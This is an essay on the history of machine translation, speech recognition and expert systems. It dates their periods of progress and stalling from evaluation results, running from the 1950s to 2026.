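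From 2007 to 2012, the best systems' raw scores rose by 4.5 points for fluency and 2.0 for adequacy. The current system scored lower on the 2012 test than on the 2007 test, by 5.9 points for fluency and 8.3 for adequacy. Adding these differences to correct for test difficulty gives five-year gains of 10.4 points for fluency and 10.3 for adequacy, averaged over seven language pairs.

Most of the measured gain comes from the correction, especially for adequacy. The correction would be too large if the current system had an unfair advantage on the older test, for example because it had trained on text from that test, which had been public for years. The ratings look fairly sound. Graham and colleagues mixed deliberately damaged translations in with the ordinary output and discarded the ratings of anyone who could not reliably tell the two apart, which left 140,000 of 220,000 judgements. Two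 automatic measures also showed gains after the same correction.

Progress was uneven across languages. Czech to English gained more than 20 points on both measures, from a low starting point. English to German gained nothing in fluency and only 2.9 points in adequacy. Taken alone, that pair's five years of almost no improvement would nearly meet this report's definition of a stall. German often puts verbs at the end of a clause, far from their position in English, and the statistical systems of the time built translations mainly from short phrases.

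### Neural translation

Neural systems overcame much of this difficulty. After deep learning revived, researchers trained a single network to translate whole sentences. Its encoder turns each source word into a list of numbers that also reflects the surrounding words, and its decoder writes the translation one word at a time. At each step, a mechanism called attention assigns a weight to every source word and gives the decoder a weighted average of the words' lists. When the decoder writes a verb at the end of a German clause, it can therefore draw directly on a word near the start of the English one.

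Luisa Bentivogli and colleagues compared the two approaches in *Neural versus Phrase-Based Machine Translation Quality* (2016), using professional translators' corrections to German machine translations of English talks. The neural system's output needed 26% less editing than the best phrase-based system's. It improved most in word order, where phrase-based systems had stalled, making about half as many errors.

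Google switched to a neural system the same year. Yonghui Wu and colleagues reported in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) that it cut translation errors by an average of 60% compared with Google's phrase-based system. They measured errors as the gap between a system's average rating and that of human translators, on a scale from 0 to 6. For Chinese to English, the old system scored 3.69, the new one 4.26 and human translators 4.64, so the gap shrank by 60%, from about 0.94 to 0.37. However, the raters judged isolated, fairly simple sentences, so they could not penalise inconsistencies across a document.

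This weakness contributed to premature announcements that machines had matched human translators. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) describes some of those claims as erroneous and attributes them to poor evaluation. In the study, professional translators who could see the surrounding text marked errors in the output of leading systems from the 2020 WMT competition. They clearly preferred the human translations, whereas online workers had ranked the systems quite differently.

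Translation research also contributed to the current boom in AI. In 2017, Google researchers introduced the transformer, a network that relies almost entirely on attention, and tested it mainly on translation. Nearly all of today's large language models are transformers.

### Where translation stands in 2026

General-purpose language models now win the WMT translation competition. In 2025, professional annotators marked errors in the output of 60 systems, working with whole documents. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best system in 14 of the 16 language pairs (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*).

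The organisers also enter translations by people, and group the best entry with any others that the ratings cannot reliably separate from it. In 2025 the human translation was in that top group for only 6 of 15 language pairs, and in the other nine at least one machine was measurably better. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) reports that the human translation was in the top group for 7 of 11 pairs the year before. The language pairs changed between the two years, so these figures don't show a clean trend. A commissioned translation is also not the best a person could produce. But the 2025 evaluation avoided the main faults behind the earlier claims by using professionals and whole documents.

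It also used harder news articles, speech transcripts and social media posts, because strong systems had begun to do too well on ordinary ones. Speech was the hardest category, probably because the automatic transcripts contained errors, and fiction was the easiest. Systems still had trouble with non-standard writing, specialist terms and grammatical gender in some languages.

The best systems have become hard to tell apart. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) re-examined eight entries from 2024. The official ratings separated them into only two groups, one containing seven of the eight, while a more detailed rating method separated them into seven. Under that method, machines scored higher than the human translation on accuracy, which is only one part of a good translation.

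The 2026 competition was again harder and added instructions that systems had to follow, such as using a glossary or a formal tone. According to *North Small Translate* (2026), the best systems had mostly "solved" an expanded version of the 2024 test, and the 2026 test is significantly more difficult. The human evaluation also grew. *In the Blind* (2026) counts 561,481 marked errors across 48 systems, and annotators graded about half of the errors as major.

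Automatic scores on this test have risen quickly. In *Hy-MT3* (2026), Tencent used language models to score dozens of systems out of 100. Its own open translation model rose from 73.0 to 85.6 in one generation, and the strongest general models, which reason before answering, scored about 87 to 93. Microsoft's commercial translation service scored 66.5.

The order at the top is less certain. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash came first with 92.6, but it was also one of the two judges. When a different model judged the same translations, DeepSeek's model scored 83.5 and was level with Qwen3.8-Max. Automatic rankings were also misleading in 2025, when a Tencent system came first in all but one language pair but human annotators rated it considerably lower.

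Errors are still common in everyday use. In a sample of 5,000 real-world texts, 56% of the translations by Tencent's previous model had at least one accuracy problem, and 21% left something out or added something. Tencent's new model cut the share with omissions or additions to about 5.5%. The organisers of the terminology task at WMT (2026) describe machine translation as nearly human for general texts in widely used languages, but far from it for scientific, technical and legal texts.

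### Dating the stall

Early progress lasted from 1954 to about 1962, as the field went from a prepared demonstration to systems that turned general Russian text into decipherable English. The stall began in the early 1960s. Like *Perceptrons*, the ALPAC report was a famous attack that came after researchers had started to leave, so it probably prolonged the stall in the United States but did not start it.

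The stall lasted about 28 years and ended around 1990 with statistical translation. Both the start and end dates are uncertain. Nobody scored systems on a common scale between Carroll's experiment and the government evaluations of the early 1990s, and Systran's adoption suggests that rule-based translation was improving somewhat. Dating the recovery to the early 2000s, when statistical systems overtook the best rule-based ones, would make the stall about 40 years long.

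The second run has continued from then until 2026. The best systems were already improving between 2007 and 2012, so neural networks sped up progress rather than ending a general stall. They did restart progress in at least one language pair, English to German, where it had nearly stopped.

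## Speech recognition, 1952 to today

In 1952, three researchers at Bell Telephone Laboratories built a machine that recognised the ten spoken digits when one particular person said them. By 1969 the best programs could recognise about 100 words with 95% accuracy. That year John Pierce, the Bell Labs manager who had chaired ALPAC, published a letter called "Whither Speech Recognition?" in the main American journal of acoustics. He suggested that most people working on the problem should stop.

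Pierce's argument resembled Bar-Hillel's case against machine translation. Furui (2015), in *Whither Speech Recognition?*, summarises it with Pierce's example of a noisy train, where native English speakers can follow a conversation that a fluent foreigner cannot. The native speakers use what they know to guess the words they miss. Pierce concluded that general speech recognition would require intelligence and knowledge of English comparable to a native speaker's. He also accused the field of producing no solid knowledge and compared its researchers to "untrustworthy engineers". Bell Labs stopped its work on speech recognition for several years, until a visiting researcher from the Japanese telephone company NTT restarted it.

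Pierce was right that sound alone is not enough. Science Applications Inc.'s *Minutes of the Speech Understanding Workshop* (1975) describe experiments in which people tried to read speech from spectrograms, pictures of how the frequencies in a sound change over time. They got about 25% of the sounds wrong, even when they could list several possibilities. When a computer suggested vocabulary words that fitted their partial readings, and they chose the ones that made sense together, they identified 96% of the words. However, later programs got much of this help from simple statistics about which words follow which.

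### The Speech Understanding Research programme

In 1971 Lawrence Roberts, who ran DARPA's computing office, started the Speech Understanding Research programme against the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee that Pierce chaired. Roberts wanted a system that could understand 10,000 words from any speaker within three years. A group of experts that included the AI pioneer Allen Newell told him this was impossible and proposed an easier goal for a system to meet within five years. It should understand connected speech, which has no pauses between words, using 1,000 words on a restricted subject in a quiet room. It should misunderstand fewer than 10% of sentences and use about 300 million instructions per second of speech. Roberts committed $3 million a year.

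Carnegie Mellon University demonstrated Harpy, the most successful system, in September 1976. It had a vocabulary of 1,011 words for searching a collection of documents, misunderstood 5% of sentences, and ran about ten times faster than the target required. Raj Reddy, who led the group, described its methods in *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding*. Before anyone spoke, a program compiled every permitted sentence, in every permitted pronunciation, into one large network. Harpy then searched for the path through the network that best matched the sound. At each step, it kept the best path so far and a few that were nearly as good, and discarded the rest, a method now called beam search.

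Two earlier Carnegie Mellon systems were much less accurate than Harpy. Hearsay-I, in which separate modules for sound, grammar and meaning proposed and tested guesses, got 69% of sentences wrong across a range of tasks. Dragon, which searched every path in a network like Harpy's, got 51% wrong and was five to ten times slower than Hearsay-I.

Harpy's 1976 results were better partly because its task was narrow. On the 1,011-word task, with sound patterns tuned to each speaker's voice, it got 3% of words wrong. In a separate test on strings of spoken digits, it got 2% wrong. The error on digits rose to 7% when one set of sound patterns was used for all 20 speakers, and to as much as 11% over the telephone. Harpy could not recognise a sentence missing from its network, and Reddy acknowledged that the design was hard to extend to vocabularies of more than 10,000 words.

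DARPA nevertheless ended the programme without paying for the five-year follow-on that Roberts had intended. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), nobody had settled the details of the tests at the outset, so people disagreed about whether Harpy had met its goals. J.C.R. Licklider, who had founded DARPA's computing office, thought the project had met its main objectives but had not produced an impressive enough device. The dispute probably doesn't fully explain the decision, because in November 1975, ten months before the Harpy demonstration, the DARPA manager in charge was already telling researchers that the agency would probably struggle to keep funding speech at the same level.

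Large-scale DARPA funding did not return until 1984, but research in industry, particularly at IBM, continued to make progress.

### Hidden Markov models

Dragon's approach lasted longer than Harpy's, although Harpy had beaten Dragon. James Baker built Dragon as a doctoral student, using a hidden Markov model, and he and his wife Janet took the method to IBM in 1975. IBM's researchers, led by Frederick Jelinek, combined it with statistics about word sequences, while most AI researchers were trying to give programs explicit knowledge of grammar and meaning. One IBM researcher said, "Every time I fire a linguist my system improves" (quoted in Neatorama, 2010).

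A hidden Markov model treats a word as a series of states, roughly one or more for each sound in it. At every moment the speaker is in one state, and each state tends to produce certain kinds of sound. The recogniser can measure the sound but not the state, which is why the states are called hidden. It works as follows:

1. It cuts the recording into short slices, typically one every 10 milliseconds, and describes each with a few dozen numbers.
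2. For each candidate word, it calculates how likely the word's states are to produce those slices, allowing for the fact that a speaker may stay in any state for more or less time.
3. It multiplies the result by a language model's probability for the word, given the words before it.
4. It chooses the sequence of words with the highest product.

For example, suppose a recording has three slices, each of which sounds either nasal or open. The word "no" has a state N followed by a state O, and "on" has the same states in reverse. Using invented numbers, suppose N produces a nasal slice 80% of the time and an open one 20%, while O produces a nasal slice 10% of the time and an open one 90%. The recogniser measures the three slices as nasal, open, open.

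If the word was "no", the speaker may have moved from N to O after the first slice, which gives 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.648, or after the second, which gives 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.144. The total is 0.792. For "on", the same two paths give 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.004 and 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.018, which total 0.022. If staying in a state and moving on are equally likely, their probabilities affect every path equally and can be ignored. The sound is therefore 36 times as likely if the word was "no" than if it was "on". But if the previous words were "please turn the lights", and "on" follows them 100 times as often as "no" does, the recogniser will choose "on".

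A long recording has far too many paths to add up one at a time. Two paths that reach the same state at the same slice have the same possible futures, so the program can merge them and keep only their combined probability. The work then grows in proportion to the length of the recording instead of exponentially. Engineers set the probabilities by training on transcribed recordings, with the same kind of repeated recounting IBM later used for translation.

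The method improved steadily as computers got faster and researchers collected more recordings. In the late 1970s, the Bakers' 1,000-word system at IBM needed about an hour to decode a sentence. They later founded Dragon Systems, which introduced dictation software in 1990. It had a 30,000-word vocabulary, but users had to pause between words. In July 1997 the company launched a program that recognized continuous speech on an ordinary PC, with a 23,000-word vocabulary.

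### Word error rate and the Switchboard tests

Speech researchers measure accuracy mainly by word error rate. They align a system's output with a correct transcript and count the words the system replaced (substitutions, S), left out (deletions, D) and added (insertions, I). The rate is (S + D + I) / N, where N is the number of words in the correct transcript.

If someone says "it is very hard to recognise speech" and the system prints "it is hard to wreck a nice beach", the system has deleted "very", replaced "recognise" with "wreck" and "speech" with "beach", and inserted "a" and "nice". That is five errors in seven spoken words, a word error rate of 71%. The measure counts every word equally, so leaving out "not" raises the rate as much as leaving out "the". The rate can exceed 100% because inserted words count as errors.

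After the argument over Harpy, DARPA and its researchers agreed on tests in advance. The US standards agency now called the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran evaluations on shared recordings, and successful techniques spread quickly between laboratories. The National Research Council noted that this may also have narrowed the range of approaches tried.

The hardest of the standard tests used ordinary telephone conversation. Switchboard, recorded in the early 1990s, contains more than 2,900 calls among about 550 Americans who did not know each other and were given a topic to discuss. CallHome contains calls between friends and relatives, who speak more informally. The table gives some of the main results.

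| Date | Recordings | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1990s | Switchboard, first published attempt | About 78% |
| Autumn 1997 | Second Switchboard collection, best system | 35.1% |
| Autumn 1997 | CallHome, best system | 53.7% |
| 2002 | Mixture of Switchboard and mobile calls, best system | 23.9% |
| Early 2010s | Switchboard part of NIST's 2000 test | About 14% |
| 2016 | Same | 5.8% |
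| 2017 | Same | 5.5% |

The 1997 scores come from ISIP, a speech research institute at Mississippi State University, which described the improvement up to then as slow but considerable. The 78% and 23.9% figures come from *Automatic Transcription of Conversational Telephone Speech* (Hain, Woodland and colleagues, 2003), which describes the Cambridge University system that won the 2002 evaluation. The 78% figure probably overstates the early gains, because the experiment behind it was mainly about identifying topics and speakers and trained on little of the data.

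### Whether the field stalled in the 2000s

Robert Fortner's essay *Rest in Peas* (2010) claimed that the accuracy of speech recognition "flat-lined in 2001", with systems recognizing about 80% of words correctly, compared with about 98% for people. Fortner blamed the systems' lack of knowledge of what words mean, a problem Pierce had identified, and argued that the statistical approach had reached a dead end.

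The scores in the table are not enough to settle the question because the test recordings changed. One Cambridge system got 25.2% of words wrong on conversations from the original Switchboard collection and 42.1% on the second collection. A change in the mix of test recordings could therefore easily hide several years of progress or give a false appearance of it.

Cambridge's 2002 work allows a fairer comparison, because some of its development tests used conversations from NIST's 2000 evaluation. An intermediate version of the system had a 19.3% error rate on these. The complete system, which also adapted to each speaker and combined several recognisers, was presumably better. In the early 2010s, the best error rate on the 2000 evaluation's full set of Switchboard conversations was about 14%. The error rate fell by at most roughly a quarter in about ten years, then by more than half in the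 next five.

There was clearly room to improve, since careful human transcribers made errors on about 4–6% of words in similar recordings. It's less clear whether enough people were still working on this test. NIST's *Rich Transcription Evaluation* lists telephone speech for the last time in October 2004, and from 2005 the evaluations covered only meetings. Some of the apparent plateau after 2004 therefore comes from a lack of official scores. The 2000s look like a severe slowdown and a borderline stall, but not the complete halt that Fortner described.

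People in the field disagreed at the time about whether speech recognition had stalled. Morgan, Zhu and colleagues (2005) wrote in *Pushing the Envelope—Aside* that the best systems "continue to improve", but that the core method of analysing sound had stayed essentially the same for decades. In 2009 Baker, Deng and colleagues, a group of leading researchers, looked for research directions that might produce a major change of method. *Why We Don't Have HAL 9000...Yet*, an industry reply to Fortner in Speech Technology, called his essay "poorly informed" and compared it to pronouncing aeronautical engineering dead because airliners can't reach the moon. As late as 2013, Cohen and Wegmann, in *Ouch*, described recognition with hidden Markov models as "maddeningly brittle".

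The technical evidence supports the pessimists about the method, but not about the subfield. Hain and colleagues found that tripling their training data from 20 hours cut the error rate by more than four percentage points, but tripling it again cut the rate by only 1.6 points. Most of the remaining gains came from combining refinements that each cut the error rate by a point or two.

The model's central assumption, that each slice of sound is independent of its neighbours once the state is known, was also wrong. Real speech changes smoothly, and each speaker's voice is consistent. In one set of experiments on recorded meetings, researchers made artificial speech that fit the model's assumptions, and the recogniser got about 2% of words wrong. When they restored the natural dependence between slices within each state, the error rose to about 12%. More data could not fix this, so the plateau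 was probably the limit of one method, as in the S-curves described earlier.

### The neural-network recovery

Recognisers had used mixtures of bell curves to judge how well a slice of sound fitted each state of a hidden Markov model. In 2011 Frank Seide and colleagues at Microsoft gave this job to a neural network with many layers, which had become practical to train by then, and left the rest of the model in place. The network took in a slice together with several of its neighbours, so it could use some of the patterns that the old system ignored. On a standard set of telephone conversations, the word error rate fell from 27.4% to 18.5%, a cut of about a third.

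In 2012, researchers from the University of Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM published a review that reported similar gains across several tasks. On Google's voice input, a neural network had an error rate of 12.3%, compared with 16.0% for an older system trained on far more speech. On YouTube videos, the network still got nearly half the words wrong.

Researchers had experimented with neural networks for speech since the 1980s, but the approach had since become much more effective. Fortner was right that the existing way of modelling sound was near its limit, but wrong that further progress would have to wait for machines that understood meaning. The recovery began within about a year of his essay.

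### The claims of human parity

In October 2016, *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* reported results from a Microsoft system that combined several neural networks. On NIST's 2000 test, the system's word error rate was 5.8% for Switchboard and 11.0% for CallHome. To measure the human error rate, Microsoft sent the same recordings through its normal commercial transcription service, in which one person types a transcript and another listens again to correct it. The transcribers received no special instructions, and their error rates were 5.9% for Switchboard and 11.3% for CallHome.

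IBM's researchers suspected that people could do better and ran their own experiment. Stolcke and Droppo (2017) report in *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* that the transcription company knew about the experiment and chose transcribers with good records. Three of them worked in parallel and a fourth checked their transcripts, making 12 to 18 passes through the recordings in total. IBM then reported the best transcriber's score.

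| Source of transcript | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's commercial transcribers | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| Microsoft's system, 2016 | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| IBM's selected transcribers | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| IBM's system, 2017 | 5.5% | 10.3% |

IBM's *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017) concluded that parity with humans was attainable on Switchboard but not yet achieved, and "a distant dream" for CallHome. IBM's method probably overstates human accuracy slightly, because it chose the best transcriber using scores on the test itself. Microsoft's method probably understates it, especially on CallHome, because its transcribers heard only short fragments from one side of a call. IBM's transcribers had access to whole conversations, so they could get used to unfamiliar names and ways of speaking.

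Other estimates of human error were no firmer. A widely cited figure of 4% came from a "personal communication" with no published data. The Linguistic Data Consortium, which distributes the recordings, found that very careful transcribers disagreed with each other on 4.1% to 4.5% of words in a similar test, and that those working quickly disagreed on 9.6%.

Critics also pointed out that 36 of the 40 Switchboard test speakers appear in the training data. Stolcke and Droppo, who both worked at Microsoft, replied that their system did worse on the other four (7.5% errors against 5.9%), but that the human transcribers did too, by almost the same margin. This suggests that those four were harder to understand, though four speakers are too few to prove much.

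They also found that people and machines made similar mistakes, mostly on short words such as "a" and "it". The main exception was that the system often confused "uh", which a speaker uses to keep talking, with "uh-huh", which tells the other person to continue. At a conference, visitors tried to tell the human transcript from the machine's and were right in 188 of 353 attempts (53%), which is not significantly better than guessing.

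Microsoft's system had therefore matched commercial transcribers doing routine work on one kind of recording, a narrower achievement than the original paper's title implied. The journal version had a more modest title, *Towards Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (2018), and specified that its human benchmark was "commercial bulk transcription". By 2021 the best published error rate on the Switchboard test was 4.3%, although the researchers acknowledged tuning the system on the test set.

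### Accuracy in 2025 and 2026

In mid-2025 the best models on a public leaderboard run by the AI company Hugging Face made errors on about 6% of words, averaged over several collections of English recordings that included meetings, company earnings calls and audiobooks. IBM had one of the leading models, but George Saon, a speech researcher there, told Tech Brew (2025) that the problem was not solved, though somebody claims it is every few years. He said overlapping voices, accents and background noise could still make the systems unreliable in real use.

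Averages also hide differences between speakers. A tutorial at the 2015 AI conference IJCAI warned that error rates were lower for native speakers and for men, and recommended reporting the share of people for whom a system works well enough. In 2020 Allison Koenecke and colleagues at Stanford tested five large companies' systems on interviews. The average error rate was 35% for Black American speakers and 19% for white ones. Systems have improved a great deal since then, but the study shows that a system can score well on standard recordings and still work much worse for a particular group.

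For most of the world's languages, the main obstacle to speech recognition has been a lack of transcribed recordings. In November 2025 Meta released a set of models covering more than 1,600 languages, about 500 of which no system had transcribed before. The largest model got fewer than 10% of characters wrong in 78% of the languages covered. This is a looser standard than getting fewer than 10% of words wrong, since one wrong character makes the whole word wrong. Still, the models extend usable recognition far beyond the few dozen languages that commercial services had concentrated on.

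### Dating the slowdown

Early progress lasted from the 1950s until about 2002, though the evidence for the first two decades is weak because laboratories had no common test. Progress may have been slow in the 1960s, as Pierce complained, but there are no scores to confirm it. Progress continued despite DARPA's withdrawal between 1976 and 1984.

The borderline stall lasted about nine years, from 2002 to 2011, compared with roughly 21 years for neural networks and 28 for machine translation. It could be dated a year or so earlier if Fortner's figures are right. The recovery began in 2011, and results were still improving in 2025.

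## Expert systems and the collapse of their market

While IBM's speech researchers were giving up on hand-written knowledge, many others in AI were building expert systems, which apply a specialist's written rules. Companies began using them around 1980, and Senator estimates commercial investment in them at about $1 billion in 1985. Within a few years many of the firms selling them had failed or reorganised, and the approach has never regained its place in AI research.

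### How a rule-based system works

A rule-based system has a list of facts about the current case, a set of if-then rules, and an inference procedure that decides which rule to apply next. Suppose a computer maker uses three rules to complete its customers' orders:

1. If the order has a disk drive but no disk controller, add a controller.
2. If a controller has no place yet and a cabinet has a free slot, put the controller in that slot.
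3. If a controller has no place yet and no cabinet has a free slot, add a cabinet with four free slots.

The inference procedure determines the order of the steps, so nobody has to write it down. For example, a customer might order a disk drive and a cabinet that is already full of other parts. The procedure compares every rule with the facts. Only rule 1 matches, so the program adds a controller. Now rule 3 matches, so the program adds a second cabinet. Then rule 2 matches, and the program puts the controller in the new cabinet. No rule matches after that, so the program stops.

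This example works forward from the facts, a method called forward chaining. Backward chaining starts from a question, such as which bacterium is causing an infection. The program finds rules that would answer the question, then checks whether their conditions hold, asking the user when necessary. With both methods, the rules are separate from the inference procedure, so in principle an engineer can extend the system by adding a rule without changing anything else.

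### DENDRAL and MYCIN

Edward Feigenbaum, the geneticist Joshua Lederberg and colleagues began work on DENDRAL at Stanford in 1965 to identify organic molecules from mass spectrometer data. A mass spectrometer breaks molecules into fragments and records the fragments' masses. A modest-sized formula can have thousands of possible structures, so DENDRAL used chemists' rules to discard most of them early.

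One DENDRAL rule detected ketones, molecules with a carbon-oxygen group (mass 28) between two other pieces. A ketone can break on either side of this group, and either break can leave a fragment that includes the group, so the rule required two peaks whose masses add up to the mass of the whole molecule plus 28. Butanone, for example, has a mass of 72 and gives peaks at 43 and 57, which add up to 100. The rule also required peaks 28 below each of these, at 15 and 29. Chemists used DENDRAL in published research.

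MYCIN, developed at Stanford in the 1970s, advised doctors on treating meningitis and blood infections. It had about 450 rules and used backward chaining. Since medical evidence is rarely conclusive, each rule had a number for how strongly its evidence supported its conclusion. One rule suggested the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* with a strength of 0.3 if the organism was rod-shaped, did not hold a standard violet dye, and could grow with or without oxygen. If a second rule supported the same conclusion with a strength of 0.4, MYCIN added 40% of the gap between 0.3 and certainty (1), giving 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.58.

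In 1979 Victor Yu and colleagues published a blinded evaluation of MYCIN's advice in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. They collected ten treatment plans for each of ten meningitis cases. MYCIN, five Stanford specialists, a research fellow, a junior doctor and a medical student each wrote one, and the tenth was the treatment the patient had actually received. Eight specialists from other institutions judged every plan without knowing who had written it or that a computer was involved.

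| Author of the plan | Judged acceptable |
|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% |
| Five Stanford specialists | 42.5% to 62.5% |
| Research fellow | 60% |
| Treatment actually given | 57.5% |
| Junior doctor | 45% |
| Medical student | 30% |

MYCIN beat the best specialist by only two judgements out of 80, so the result is best read as a tie with the top of the group. All ten cases were also infections of a kind that MYCIN had rules for. Still, the test was unusually careful for its time, and MYCIN passed. But doctors never used it in routine care. A consultation meant typing answers to questions for about half an hour, and, as Senator points out, diagnosis is only a small part of a doctor's job.

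### XCON

The first big commercial success was a program for a duller task, configuring orders for VAX computers at Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). Customers could choose from hundreds of parts, so most orders were one of a kind. Staff had to check each order for missing or incompatible parts and work out where everything went. DEC had tried several times to automate this with conventional programs and failed.

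John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University (not the Drew McDermott of the "AI winter" panel) then wrote a rule-based program called R1, which DEC renamed XCON. It worked by forward chaining, like the example above, but a typical order took about 1,000 steps. In *The Formative Years* (1981), he recounts building a prototype of about 250 rules in three months. At the end of 1979, six experts checked its work on 50 recent orders and found 12 mistakes, nearly all at a level of detail that the human staff did not attempt. DEC began using the program regularly in January 1980.

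By 1986 XCON was saving DEC an estimated $40 million a year, according to a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig that Muehlhauser quotes. In 1988 DEC had 40 expert systems in use. The chemical company DuPont had 100, which it estimated saved $10 million a year, and 500 more in development. That is an average saving of $100,000 per system, about the cost of employing one or two engineers, so DuPont's systems could pay for themselves only if they were cheap to maintain. In Britain, Butler Cox (1987), a consultancy, found only a few successful large applications but many small ones with genuine benefits. d'Agapeyeff and Hawkins, in a survey for a British government research programme, also found that the systems in use there were relatively simple.

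### Why XCON's success was hard to repeat

Experts could not simply list what they knew, so McDermott would show them XCON's output, wait for them to spot a mistake, and turn the conversation that followed into rules. They wrongly assured him that they had already told him everything relevant to two parts of the task. Basic facts were also hard to collect. DEC supported 420 components for its main VAX model, and gathering eight to ten facts about each took three months of work because no single source had them.

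The prototype could configure simple orders, and McDermott guessed that it had half the rules it needed. Five months later it had three times as many rules. Special situations had required twice as much knowledge as the basic task. Muehlhauser notes that in 1982 *Fortune* magazine called the general mistake the "first-step fallacy", which means treating success with a simple system as the first step towards a practical one.

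Rules also affect one another. In the three-rule example, suppose the company starts selling a controller that takes up two slots. Rule 2 will now put it into a cabinet with one free slot, and rule 3 will not add a cabinet because a slot appears to be free. A fourth rule for wide controllers helps only if the inference procedure applies it before rule 2, so the engineer who adds it has to know about the other three. A system with 250 rules has about 31,000 pairs of rules that could interact, and one with 6,200 has about 19 million. XCON's designers grouped rules by subtask, which limited the problem but did not remove it.

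Expert systems were unreliable outside their subject, and even near its edge, a weakness that Senator calls brittleness. Douglas Lenat, an AI researcher who spent most of his career on this problem, joked that a medical program asked about a rusty car might diagnose measles.

The largest cost was probably upkeep, according to Polit, in *R1 And Beyond* (1984), an account by a DEC employee. XCON's record is the best evidence of how that cost grew:

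| Date | Rules | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 | Prototype |
| September 1979 | 750 | Ready for testing |
| Mid-1980 | 500 | Rewritten in a better rule language |
| December 1980 | 850 | In use at DEC's US assembly plants |
| About 1984 | 2,500 | Covers all VAX-11 computers made in the US |
| 1987 | 6,200 | Successor under development |

Early in this period McDermott thought that growth was going well, and he reported that new abilities had required almost no change to existing rules. However, users filed problem reports on about 40% of orders in the last eight months of 1980. Roughly two-fifths of those reports came from bad input or user confusion, which leaves real faults in about a quarter of orders. The rewrite that year removed a third of the rules while adding features, which suggests that piecemeal additions had quickly tangled the program.

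*Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that by 1987 about half of XCON's 6,200 rules were changing every year, or about 12 every working day. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but it was getting harder to change, so DEC designed a new rule language, RIME, and started writing a successor in it. The rule changes came largely from changes in DEC's products, which no improvement in the program could slow down. DEC could afford this work because XCON handled a large volume of expensive orders, and few other tasks offered savings on that scale.

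### The Fifth Generation and the Lisp machines

Governments invested in the same idea on a larger scale. Japan's Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan begun in 1982, aimed to build parallel computers for logical inference. The target was 100 million to a billion inferences per second, when existing machines managed perhaps 100,000. The final prototypes reached the bottom of that range, but few people had a use for them. In June 1992 Andrew Pollack reported in *The New York Times* that Japan had spent more than $400 million, had produced little that its computer industry wanted, and was offering to give the software away.

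The project thus came close to its hardware goal but missed its purpose. Faster inference did not address the main limitation of expert systems, which was that people still had to supply their knowledge by hand.

Most AI programs were written in Lisp, and American firms such as Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc. sold workstations designed to run it quickly, with unusually good programming tools. Manufacturers had built only about 7,000 of these machines by 1988. By then, Sun, Apollo and others were selling general-purpose workstations to a much larger market, and the revenue paid for faster improvement. Software companies were also selling good versions of Lisp for these workstations. Demand for Lisp machines collapsed in 1987. Lisp Machines Inc. went bankrupt that year, and Symbolics followed in 1993.

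Histories often say that a half-billion-dollar industry disappeared almost overnight. That figure is more plausible as total sales than as yearly revenue, since 7,000 Lisp machines at around $70,000 each come to roughly half a billion dollars. The collapse is weak evidence against expert systems, because customers were moving to cheaper computers that could run the same programs. The British survey had already found that American workstations made little impact in Britain, where most companies used ordinary personal computers.

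Software vendors had a different problem. Teknowledge, Inference Corporation, Carnegie Group and IntelliCorp sold "shells", which were expert systems without the rules, but customers wanted finished systems for their industry because most of the cost lay in gathering the knowledge that the shells lacked. Senator reports that none of the four companies still exists. IntelliCorp had moved into object-oriented programming, a general way of structuring software. An investment analyst writing in Software Memories' *AI memories* considered this a better fit for its product.

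### How many systems survived

The bankruptcies do not show whether customers stopped using the expert systems they already had. The best evidence on this is in *Early Expert-Systems* (Gill, 1995), a telephone survey of systems listed in a 1987 catalogue of commercial applications. By 1992, about a third were thriving, but most had fallen into disuse or been abandoned. If a third survived five years, an average of about 20% of the remaining systems fell out of use each year.

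That rate sounds high, but there is no comparable figure for ordinary business software of the period. Gill's sample could also overstate survival, because owners of abandoned systems were presumably harder to trace, or understate it, because a catalogue from 1987 probably included many early experiments that nobody expected to keep.

Gill found that technical performance and economic results did not explain the short lives of these systems. The main reasons were managerial:

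- users did not accept the system
- the company could not keep the people who had built it
- the handover from development to maintenance went badly
- the organisation's priorities changed

Given XCON's history, two of these look partly technical. DEC needed about a year and much help from Carnegie Mellon before its own staff could maintain XCON. A system whose rules go out of date every few months cannot run for years after its author leaves, as conventional programs often can. The method itself was therefore partly responsible for what managers saw as a staffing problem.

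Companies kept building expert systems after the crash. *A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* found published records of 440 in use, and 97% of the papers dated from 1986 or later. Papers appear some time after the work they describe, and people rarely write up failures, so we can't tell from this count how well the systems lasted.

Gill notes that the expert systems market turned out to be about a tenth of the predicted $4 billion. Russell and Norvig write in their textbook that the AI industry reached billions of dollars in 1988, but their total includes robots, vision systems and specialised hardware.

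### Failure or absorption

People who say expert systems failed mostly agree on the facts with those who say ordinary software absorbed them. Rules became a feature of Oracle and other database systems. NASA's rule language CLIPS drew on one of the commercial shells. Most vendors disappeared, according to KMWorld's *Getting answers to questions*, but the survivors did well with narrow, well-understood problems, and other companies built elements of AI into their products.

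The configurator AT&T built for its telephone equipment shows what absorption involved. In *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* (1993), Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues explain that they avoided XCON's design because of its maintenance costs. They stored most product knowledge as descriptions of parts and their permitted combinations, which a program could check for contradictions, and used rules only where descriptions were not enough. Some AT&T products changed almost as fast as DEC's. Preparing a factory order had taken 7 to 14 days, and the new system could do it at the push of a button.

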